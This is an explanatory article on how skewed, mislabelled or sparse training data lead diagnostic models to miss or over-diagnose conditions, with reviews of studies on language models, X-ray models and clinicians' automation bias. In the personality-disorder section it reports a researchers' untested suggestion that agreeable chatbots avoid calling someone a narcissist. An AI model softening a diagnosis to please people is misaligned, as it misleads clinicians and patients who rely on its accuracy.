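*Prior2Posterior* (2024) reports that a trained network can behave as if it had learned different base rates from those in its training set, so correcting for the training-set rates may be wrong. Its method estimates the learned rates from the model's average output and corrects for those instead. On two collections of non-medical images with many rare categories, this improved the results of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

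Developers can also reweight the training data so that a mistake on a B patient counts more than a mistake on an A patient. This works in simple models, but Menon and colleagues point out that it has little effect on a model that can fit every training example perfectly, because such a model has no training mistakes left to weight.

### When the labels are wrong

The same correction fails if the skew comes from mislabelling. This time the training data include all 100 patients in their true proportions, but doctors have recorded 20 of the 30 B patients as having A. If the errors were random, 16 of those 20 patients have the finding.

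| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 37 | 53 | 90 |
| Recorded as B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model learns that 8 of the 45 patients with the finding have B, a probability of 0.18. Multiplying the odds by 3.86, as before, raises the probability only to 0.45, so A still ranks first and the model still misses all 30 B patients.

Correcting the base rate assumes that the finding is as common among the training cases of A as among people who really have A. The 16 hidden B patients have raised its frequency in the A group from 30% to 41%, so even after the correction, the finding looks like weaker evidence for B than it is.

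Counting labels can't distinguish mislabelling from over-sampling, but checking how often the finding occurs can help. It occurs in 35% of cases in the over-sampled data, compared with 45% of real patients. In the mislabelled data the figure is still 45%, because mislabelling changes the recorded diagnoses but not which patients are included.

Learning from positive and unlabelled data, a branch of machine learning, deals with this second problem by treating a recorded diagnosis as reliable and a missing one as unknown. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the correction for cases missed at random, which is to divide the model's probability by the share of true cases that doctors recorded. Here doctors recorded a third of the B patients, so the corrected probability is 0.178 ÷ (1/3) = 0.53. Random mislabelling doesn't change how the model ranks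 patients, because it shrinks every patient's probability of B by the same factor.

Doctors rarely miss patients at random, though. Bekker and Davis describe a more realistic pattern in which the patients who most resemble those without the disease are the least likely to be diagnosed. Suppose the doctors in the example miss all 6 B patients who lack the finding and 14 of the 24 who have it. They still record 10 of the 30, but now all 10 have the finding. The model gives patients with the finding a probability of 10/45, or 0.22, and dividing by a third produces 0.67, which is too high. It gives patients without the finding a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is divided by, although the true figure is 0.11.

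A developer could correct the 0.22 by dividing it by 10/24, the recorded share among patients with the finding alone. But this requires knowing how likely doctors are to recognise each kind of patient, and diagnosis records alone don't contain that information. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that the assumption of random recording often fails in real data and proposes methods that let the chance of a label vary from case to case.

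In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how far recording departs from random, using 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Of the participants with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for diabetes on record. The equivalent figures were 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia (low haemoglobin). These figures probably overstate the number of missed patients, because one abnormal result isn't a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value doesn't need one.

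Diagnoses were more likely to be missing for some participants than for others. The researchers predicted each participant's chance of already having a recorded diagnosis from information such as age and recent contact with a doctor. Among participants with diabetic blood sugar, 20% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted chance had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 98% of those in the highest tenth. Dividing every probability by the overall share of cases that were recorded would have given badly wrong results for both groups.

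### Too few examples

A model can also miss B because it was trained on too few cases to learn what B looks like. The finding occurs in 80% of B patients, but if the training data include only 10 of them, there is about a 12% chance that 6 or fewer have it. If exactly 6 do, the model learns a rate of 60%. Even with the true base rates and the correct rate of the finding in A, it then gives patients with the finding a 0.46 probability of B and reports A. With 100 B patients in the training data, the chance of an error large enough to make the model report A is below 1%.

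Real models use dozens or hundreds of findings, often in combination, so they need far more cases than this. Base-rate correction and logit adjustment both assume that the model has learned correctly how each condition appears. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states that the correction is valid only if each class looks the same in training as in use, and a few cases of a rare condition may not cover the variety that turns up later.

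Copying the 10 patients ten times doesn't help, because the copies have the same findings. Some developers instead use a technique called SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending the features of similar real ones. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues warn in *Tipping the Balance* (2026) that the blends can be medically impossible, for example when SMOTE averages categories, or laboratory values that constrain one another.

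### Estimating base rates at a new site

All these corrections need the true base rate, which a hospital that has just bought a model may not know. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays from the past year, in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. One week in January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The true rate may be higher still, because a model trained on data with such a low base rate will tend to classify ambiguous cases as negative.

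They showed how to recover the base rate without any new diagnoses. A model's positive results are a mixture of true and false positives:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The developer measures sensitivity and the false positive rate on labelled data, counts how many patients the model flags at the new site, and solves for the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

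In the example, a model that flags everyone with the finding has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%. At a site where it flags 45% of patients, the estimated base rate of B is (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30, which matches the true rate.

This works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as it flags B patients more often than A patients. The skewed model that always reports A flags nobody, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The developer can use the model's probabilities instead. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) covers a second family of methods, which find the base rate that makes the new patients' findings most likely. One version corrects every patient's probability, takes the average as a new base rate and repeats. Starting from the 10% in the over-sampled data, the estimate rises to 12%, then 14%, and eventually settles at 30%.

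Lipton and colleagues assume that a disease causes the same symptoms everywhere and only its frequency changes. They consider this assumption reasonable for medical diagnosis, but it can fail when the training data come mostly from severe cases. If B were milder at the new site and only 60% of B patients had the finding, the model would flag 39% of patients, and the estimate of B's frequency would be 18% instead of 30%.

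Mislabelled records also make the method fail. In the example, the false positive rate measured against the mislabelled data is 41%, because the 16 hidden B patients with the finding are counted as false positives. The formula then gives (0.45 − 0.41) ÷ (0.80 − 0.41), or 0.10. This matches the recorded share of B, so a developer could easily mistake it for independent confirmation that the records are right.

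A model needs checking at a new site even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, because the disease may be more or less common there. In an illustration from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If half of all lesions are malignant, 40 of every 45 it flags are cancers. If a tenth are malignant, only 8 of every 17 it flags are cancers. The paper, which examined 30 medical image tasks, recommends estimating the new site's base rate first, then recalibrating the model and resetting its decision rule.

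### Does rebalancing make models worse?

Developers who worry about rare diseases often rebalance the training data until half the patients have the condition. Several groups of statisticians argue against this. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested the practice on data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The researchers trained models on the original data and on data rebalanced by removing benign cases, duplicating malignant cases, or adding artificial malignant cases generated by SMOTE.

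Rebalancing didn't help the models tell malignant tumours from benign ones (AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it), but it made their predicted probabilities of malignancy far too high. The calibration intercept is zero when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. It was close to zero with the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing.

Bayes' rule predicts almost exactly this. Going from 518 malignant cases among 2,695 to an even split multiplies the base-rate odds of malignancy by 4.2, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44. A woman whose true risk is 20% would be told it is about 51%.

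The result holds for other methods, with some exceptions. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 combinations of learning method and rebalancing on 18 kinds of simulated data set. Rebalanced models nearly always overestimated risk. Recalibration corrected the average predicted risk but not the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Rebalancing improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients by risk, most clearly when only 2% of patients had the condition.

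Andersen and colleagues then tried rebalancing on ten real clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the technique, and calibration generally got worse. In one case, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, discarding patients from the common group raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but increased the average squared error of the probabilities about sevenfold. The researchers tested only even splits, so a milder adjustment might do less harm.

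This is good evidence against rebalancing to 50% by default, but not against correcting a skew. The original training data in these studies generally had about the same share of cases as the test data, so there was no over-represented diagnosis to correct. If 90% of the records are A but only 70% of the clinic's patients have A, a model trained on the unadjusted records will also give wrong probabilities. The remedy for bad rebalancing is the base-rate correction described earlier in this section. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derived such a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data, and found that it generally improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients.

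### Thresholds and the costs of errors

Another objection is that the decision rule may be at fault rather than the data. With two conditions, reporting the top-ranked diagnosis means reporting B only when its probability exceeds 0.5, a threshold that seldom has a medical basis. In the ovarian study, the model trained on the original data caught 31% of malignant tumours at that threshold. Lowering it to 0.19, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised the figure to about 70%. Rebalancing the data achieved much the same result but distorted the probabilities.

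The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain that treating everyone above a threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to 9 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In general, a threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives per true positive. If missing B is twice as harmful as treating someone for it unnecessarily, the threshold should be one third.

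| Training data | P(B), finding present | P(B), finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| True base rates | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| A over-sampled | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| B mislabelled at random | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B mislabelled, patients without the finding missed first | 0.22 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of one third, a model with the true base rates flags the patients with the finding and catches 24 of the 30 B patients. All three skewed models flag nobody. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would recover the same 24 patients with each skewed model, so the objection is partly right. But a threshold of 0.15 no longer reflects the harm of each error. The developer would be choosing it to cancel out the skew, and would need a new one whenever the skew changed. A clinician who sees only the top-ranked diagnosis can't adjust the threshold at all.

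Changing the threshold can't correct a model that ranks patients in the wrong order. To test for this error, Jeong and colleagues trained models on UK Biobank participants' earlier medical records, applied them to people with no recorded diagnosis, and picked the 10% with the highest scores, as a clinic might when choosing whom to test. Every model selected the same number of people, so a poorly chosen threshold couldn't explain any difference between them.

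Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetic blood sugar, 23% fewer with reduced kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia than models trained on blood test results. Finding each case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood test results, 15 with the model trained on diagnoses and 33 with random testing.

Wrong labels may not account for the whole gap. The models trained on blood tests learned only from people without a diagnosis, the group the researchers then used them on, while the models trained on recorded diagnoses learned from everyone. In a fairer comparison, both kinds of model learned from the same people, but one kind counted people with abnormal blood tests as cases in addition to those with a recorded diagnosis. The models trained on recorded diagnoses alone still found 8–20% fewer cases.

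The researchers also tried correcting the models by allowing the chance of a recorded diagnosis to vary between patients. The corrected models found more cases of anaemia and reduced kidney function, but for anaemia and diabetes, boosting models (which combine many small decision trees) did better when trained directly on the blood tests. The correction relied on those tests to estimate which patients had unrecorded conditions, so a hospital with only diagnosis codes could not have used it.

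## Which conditions current models over-diagnose and miss

Most recent tests of diagnostic AI involve large language models, the software behind chatbots. These models learn mainly from books, articles and websites rather than labelled patient records, so a condition can be over-represented in their training if those sources discuss it disproportionately often. Several tests have found that the models recognise some conditions far better than others, but it is much harder to establish whether the training data cause these differences.

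### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, December 2025) tested 16 models and model variants on the life stories of seven people, transcribed from long interviews in Polish. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves an inflated sense of importance and a need for admiration. The seventh was a healthy volunteer. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis in person.

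Every model read each story three times. Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists read each story once, without knowing the diagnoses. Models and clinicians could name any disorder.

| True diagnosis | Correct answers, models | Correct answers, clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Narcissistic | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| No disorder | 87.5% | 60.0% |

Borderline personality disorder made up 54% of all the diagnoses that models and clinicians gave, although only three of the seven stories (43%) came from patients with it. Clinicians were always right when they diagnosed it, but more than a quarter of the models' borderline diagnoses were wrong. Since the models seldom mistook the healthy volunteer for a patient, most of these errors must have involved the narcissistic patients. The models also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times in 336 attempts, though nobody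 in the study had it.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro ever recognised narcissistic personality disorder, each in one of the three patients who had it. The other models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, never did. This failure is not obvious from the overall scores. Twelve of the 16 models got 12 of their 21 answers right (57%), which is above the clinicians' average of 51%. A model would get exactly this score if it recognised every borderline patient and the healthy volunteer but missed every narcissistic patient.

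Drożdż and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Researchers have published much more about borderline personality disorder than about other personality disorders, which may make models more likely to diagnose it. Developers also train chatbots to be agreeable, which may make them less likely to call someone a narcissist. One result fits the second explanation. Models chose the right severity, on a four-point scale, in 41% of their assessments of the narcissistic patients' stories, compared with 22% for the clinicians, so the models often seem to have detected a serious problem without naming the disorder.

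Three patients with narcissistic personality disorder are very few, however many times the models read their stories. If borderline personality disorder is much more common than the narcissistic kind among psychiatric patients, a model should lean toward it when a story fits both. In a test with three patients with each disorder, this preference would look like over-diagnosis.

The same difficulty affects most studies of missed diagnoses. As in the earlier example with conditions A and B, a model that reports only the top-ranked diagnosis can miss every patient with the less common condition, even if the training data match the true frequencies. A high miss rate alone therefore does not show that another diagnosis was over-represented. To show that, researchers have to compare frequencies in the training data with the true ones, or change the training data and see whether the misses change.

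### Psychiatric disorders with overlapping symptoms

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) covers far more cases, but they are artificial. Experts put diagnostic rules for 23 psychiatric disorders into a structured form and checked them, and language models then wrote 24,750 cases from those rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the 22 models tested, with 62.7%.

| Type of case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.1 70B |
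|---|---|---|---|
| Written like a medical chart | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Told in the patient's own words | 91% | 90% | 81% |
| Two similar disorders, with a detail that rules one out | 75% | 70% | 35% |
| Two similar disorders, with no such detail | 15% | 22% | 40% |

For the cases in the last row, the correct answer named both disorders. The commercial models usually named only one, even though the instructions allowed more. A doctor reading that answer would not learn that a second diagnosis was still possible, just as when software reports only the top-ranked diagnosis. Open models, which anyone can download, tended to make the opposite mistake by keeping a disorder that the case had ruled out.

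Models had much more trouble with some disorders than with others. They often confused schizoaffective disorder (psychosis combined with depression or mania) with schizophrenia and with bipolar disorder. They also struggled to identify persistent depressive disorder, a long-lasting form of depression. The researchers suspect that models couldn't use its duration to distinguish it from the more familiar major depression.

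Accuracy dropped especially sharply for attention deficit disorder and for schizophrenia and related disorders when the case was in the patient's own words. According to *MENTALBENCH*, earlier research had neglected several of these disorders, particularly schizoaffective disorder. *MENTALBENCH* describes a correlation between this neglect and the drop in accuracy. The correlation is indirect because the researchers counted which disorders earlier computing studies had covered, not how often each appears in the models' training text. The neglected disorders may also be harder to diagnose. Separating schizoaffective disorder from major depression depends on whether the psychosis lasted at least two weeks on its own, which a patient may describe only vaguely.

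### Rare diseases in hospital notes

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on patients with rare diseases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital data set. The researchers searched the notes of 1,000 patients because billing codes miss many rare diseases. More than half of the entries in Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, have no direct equivalent in the ICD. A language model picked out possible mentions and four medical students checked them, which left 145 patients with 192 rare diagnoses in total. The researchers then gave the five models a list of each patient's symptoms and findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases.

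| Model | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18% | 38% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13% | 33% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9% | 26% |
| Mixtral | 7% | 23% |

Even the best model missed 60% of the diseases. Common conditions probably didn't displace them from the models' answers, since the instructions asked only for rare diseases, but better-known rare diseases may have. Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that the patients whom models diagnosed correctly had many of the findings that Orphanet lists as typical of their disease, while the patients whom models missed had fewer. The average patient's list had 128 findings, many of them presumably unrelated to the rare disease. The study didn't measure how often each disease appears in training text, so it offers no direct evidence about the effect of frequency.

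*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) compared how well models diagnose diseases of different rarity. It used 2,000 records of patients with confirmed diagnoses, drawn at random from a collection in which nearly half the patients have an ultra-rare disease, meaning one that affects fewer than one person in 100,000. Eight small open models, of the kind a hospital could run on its own computers, ranked the correct disease first for about 40% of patients with less rare diseases, but none did so for more than 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. The gap narrows if each disease counts once, however many patients have it, but the models still did two to six times better on the less rare diseases.

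A hospital might hope to avoid the errors by using only the answers a model is most confident about. Jiang and colleagues show why this can't work for the small models. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, then

accuracy on the answered cases ≤ min(1, p ÷ c)

When only 4.6% of a model's answers are correct, accuracy among the 10% it is surest of can't exceed 46%, even if that 10% includes every correct answer. The models were badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases.

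Larger and newer models do much better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest and largest in this test, ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first for 18.6% of patients, and for 22.4% when it reasoned at length before answering. A much simpler program that compares a patient's findings with a written profile of each disease did so for 25.6%, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The simple program has one profile per disease, however many people have the disease or write about it, so frequency can't bias it directly. It still failed to rank the right disease first for about three quarters of the ultra-rare patients. Much of the difficulty must therefore have other causes, such as findings that fit many diseases or profiles based on only a few known patients.

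### False reassurance

Models also miss common conditions. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) reports that models left out patients' additional conditions and complications, especially metabolic and cardiovascular ones, in close to half of the 45 cases that had them. Diabetes and heart disease appear constantly in medical writing, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the omissions.

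Models can also lean toward ruling out disease. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models measurements from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether each patient had a particular disease. They used 200 diseases, after excluding the most common diagnosis codes. The models were 30 to 50 percentage points better at recognising that a disease was absent than that it was present. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was right for 80% of the patients without the disease in question but only 36% of those with it.

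Two models with extra medical training showed a smaller gap. The bias was most harmful when a patient's illness looked unusual. In one task, the models saw pairs of patients with the same disease but very different measurements, and none of the 13 models recognised the disease in more than 53% of these patients.

These results overstate the problem somewhat. The correct answers came from codes for the whole stay in intensive care, so some patients may have developed the disease, or signs of it, after the first day. And for most diseases on the list, "no" is correct for the great majority of patients, so a model with accurate base rates would also answer "no" often. Yu and colleagues didn't examine the models' training data.

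The best-known example of false reassurance is an older X-ray study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained image models on each of three public collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The models could give each image several labels, including "no finding". The researchers defined under-diagnosis as labelling a sick patient's X-ray "no finding". They considered this worse than naming the wrong disease, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor who may correct it.

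In the Boston collection, false "no finding" labels were more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased toward labelling them healthy. Poor image quality or careless labels would be expected to produce errors in both directions. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, the rates of false "no finding" labels were instead highest among men and patients over 80. However, that hospital admits only patients whose illness its doctors are studying, and the test included just 37 clear X-rays from people over 80.

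Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues thought the bias probably came from the data. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and both the software and the radiologists may have missed more disease in some groups than in others. They had no independent diagnoses to check this against. Real differences in disease rates may also have contributed, because patients under 20 were far less likely to be ill. Among patients the models labelled "no finding", younger patients were less likely to be sick than older ones, and women less likely than men. A model can therefore miss a larger share of the sick patients in a group and still be right more often when it calls someone in that group healthy.

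### A model trained to copy clinicians

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model designed to copy clinicians' diagnostic habits. With language models and X-ray collections, researchers can only guess at the habits behind the training data. This model predicts which of 669 diagnoses a primary care clinician would record for a patient aged 65 or over. The researchers trained it on visits between 2015 and 2021 at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, and tested it on visits from 2022 and 2023. The whole data set had 707,598 visits.

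Half of the visits included a hypertension diagnosis, but most of the 669 diagnoses appeared fewer than 25 times in the 104,799 test visits. The model's AUC was typically 1.00 for the most common diagnoses and 0.83 for the least common. The researchers knew how often each diagnosis occurred in training, so the link between frequency and performance is much clearer than it is for language models. It is still a correlation, since uncommon diagnoses may also be harder to predict from a record.

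The near-perfect scores for common diagnoses are less impressive than they look, because the model apparently learned to repeat diagnoses already in the record. Removing patients' earlier diagnoses from the input reduced the average AUC across all diagnoses from 0.90 to 0.65, while removing any other type of information made little difference. Repeating earlier diagnoses works well for a patient with long-standing hypertension, but the record of a patient with undiagnosed heart failure lacks the information the model relies on most.

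Streiffer and colleagues warn that the model may have learned from clinicians to miss certain conditions in older people, such as delirium (sudden confusion), heart failure and depression. They didn't measure whether it had, and couldn't have done so with their test labels, which came from the same clinicians' records.

They also had ten clinicians review lists of diagnoses for 799 visits without knowing whether each list came from a model or from the clinician who had seen the patient. The reviewers counted the diagnoses they disagreed with and any they thought were missing. The typical total was one per visit for both models and clinicians, and the results were close enough to count as equivalent. This is reasonable evidence that the models' suggestions are no worse than ordinary practice. It can't rule out that models and clinicians miss the same conditions, because the reviewers worked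 from the chart and may overlook those conditions too.

To have the model copy the best clinicians, the researchers asked staff to name colleagues who were especially good at diagnosis, selected 25 of them and trained the model further on their visits. The average AUC fell to 0.82. However, the researchers scored this version against the recorded diagnoses too, so any condition that it caught and the clinician had missed would have counted as an error.

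### How often diseases appear in training text

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a label count is how often each disease appears in its training text. Few developers publish that text, so in *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) used the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and models trained only on it. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for different ethnic groups and genders. For the 15 diseases with usable official statistics, they compared the counts with the disease's actual US prevalence in each group.

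In the text, White people were the ethnic group that appeared most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, whereas in the official figures Indigenous people often had the highest rates. The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to sentences saying that patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group. The models' rankings of the groups barely correlated with the true rankings. They usually matched the text somewhat better, but still not well, and the larger models matched the text's gender pattern less closely than the smaller ones.

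*Cross-Care* ranks groups of people within each disease rather than comparing diseases with each other. It shows whether a model's output misrepresents who gets lupus, but not whether it overstates how common lupus is. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), which compared online text with GPT-4's output and US disease rates, also looked at race and gender.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models interpreted clinical jargon more accurately when it appeared more often in their training text. Many terms common in doctors' notes were rare in that text. A model could therefore do badly with a common condition because its training text seldom included the abbreviations doctors use for it.

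The strongest evidence that frequency affects what language models know comes from outside medicine. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which models did better on general-knowledge questions about subjects mentioned more often in their training text. In one of these studies, Kandpal and colleagues also retrained models to examine the connection. By 2025, researchers had hardly studied the question for biomedical knowledge.

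Jiang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of text fully explains the models' poor results on ultra-rare diseases. They compared diseases that texts mention about equally often, which should have eliminated the gap in results if the explanation were correct. The gap stayed almost the same size, but they had too few matched pairs to rule the explanation out.

### Training on more rare diseases

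Journals tend to publish case reports because the cases are unusual, so rare diseases make up a far larger share of that literature than of an ordinary clinic's patients. A developer can take advantage of this by training a model on case reports.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a DeepSeek model trained further on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 hospital records and 30,101 published case reports. RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct disease first in 71.9% of 283 cases from hospitals that had supplied no training data, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.

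The researchers also gave other models the same kind of training and measured the effect of each stage. Training on the rare-disease texts improved accuracy by an average of 11.8% on records from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, 9.6% on records from other hospitals and 4.4% on a public set of cases. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between common and rare diseases, because the researchers changed the training data and the models then missed fewer diagnoses. But the new texts also taught the models medical facts and the style of hospital records, so the gain may not come only from rare diseases appearing more often in the training data.

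*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with models trained on different numbers of rare-disease cases simulated by GPT-4o. The correct disease was among the top five suggestions 70.9% of the time for a model trained on 8,813 cases, and 88.0% of the time for one trained on 21,782. On cases simulated by Claude, the second model's rate was only 44.2%, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the way GPT-4o writes cases.

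The information a model receives can matter more than its training or size. When RareSeek-R1 was given complete records from the hospitals that supplied its training data, it ranked the correct disease first for 68.4% of patients. This fell to 19.2% when it was given only a list of symptoms and findings extracted from the same records. Complete records may include scans, family history and genetic results, some of which nearly reveal the diagnosis. *MIMIC-RD* and Jiang and colleagues used only lists of findings, which may explain much of their low scores.

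Newer general models diagnose rare diseases better than older ones, even without special training in them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Accuracy rose from 16% with GPT-4o mini to 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did better on common conditions such as heart attacks than on rare ones. This evidence is weak because the cases are fictional and the models may have learned from a public fan website that gives the plots and diagnoses.

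These rare-disease tests don't measure how often a model would diagnose a rare disease in someone who doesn't have one, because every real or simulated patient in them had a rare-disease diagnosis. A model trained mainly on rare cases could score very well on these tests and still give too many patients with ordinary headaches or tiredness a rare diagnosis. Challen and colleagues expected this error from training data in which rare diseases are over-represented. Finding it would require a test on the ordinary mix of patients who visit a clinic.

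## How a suggested diagnosis changes what clinicians test for and record

A skewed model changes medical records only if clinicians act on its output. They may do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinicians using decision-support software.

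The effect on the records depends on which patients the clinician and the model would each have diagnosed correctly. In the malaria example, doctors working alone recognise 60 of the 100 meningitis patients. Suppose a skewed model recognises only 50, made up of 40 whom the doctors would also have recognised and 10 whom they would have missed. Its advice is then helpful for 10 patients and harmful for 20:

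cases found = 60 + 10 × (share of helpful advice followed) − 20 × (share of harmful advice followed)

If doctors follow half of the helpful advice and half of the harmful advice, they find 60 + 5 − 10 = 55 cases, and meningitis falls from 6% of the records to 5.5%. If they follow 80% of the helpful advice and 20% of the harmful advice, they find 64 cases, more than the 60 they would have found alone, even though the model is worse than they are. If the model misses exactly the same patients as the doctors, the number of cases they find stays the same.

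To predict how a model will change medical records, researchers need to know how clinicians respond to good advice, how they respond to bad advice, and what they would have done without advice, but few experiments measure all three.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure (lungs that suddenly can't supply enough oxygen) from written case descriptions. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the participants worked in 13 US states and each viewed nine cases. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD.

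The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without an AI model. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

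About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. With the accurate model, the heatmap increased the gain to 4.4 points. With the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. This should have warned clinicians, but it didn't help them recover from the bad advice.

These figures suggest that, without heatmaps, clinicians would do worse on average than with no model if they received biased advice for more than roughly 20% of their patients and reasonably accurate advice for the rest. At that share, 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), the harm from biased advice cancels out the benefit of reasonably accurate advice. This estimate assumes that each kind of advice has the same effect when clinicians see a mixture.

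The model that favoured pneumonia in elderly patients resembles one trained on records that over-represent pneumonia among the oldest patients. However, the 11.3-point figure combines all three diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how many cases of heart failure or COPD were misdiagnosed as pneumonia.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also from 2023, produced much larger effects. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists used the standard BI-RADS scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

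| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from software, not how often any real product misleads them.

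More recent experiments have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

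Physicians given error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points. The group given the errors also scored 14.0 points lower on quality of reasoning. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in correct diagnoses was about 29 points in the other three.

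The trial had no group without advice, so some of the 29 points could reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

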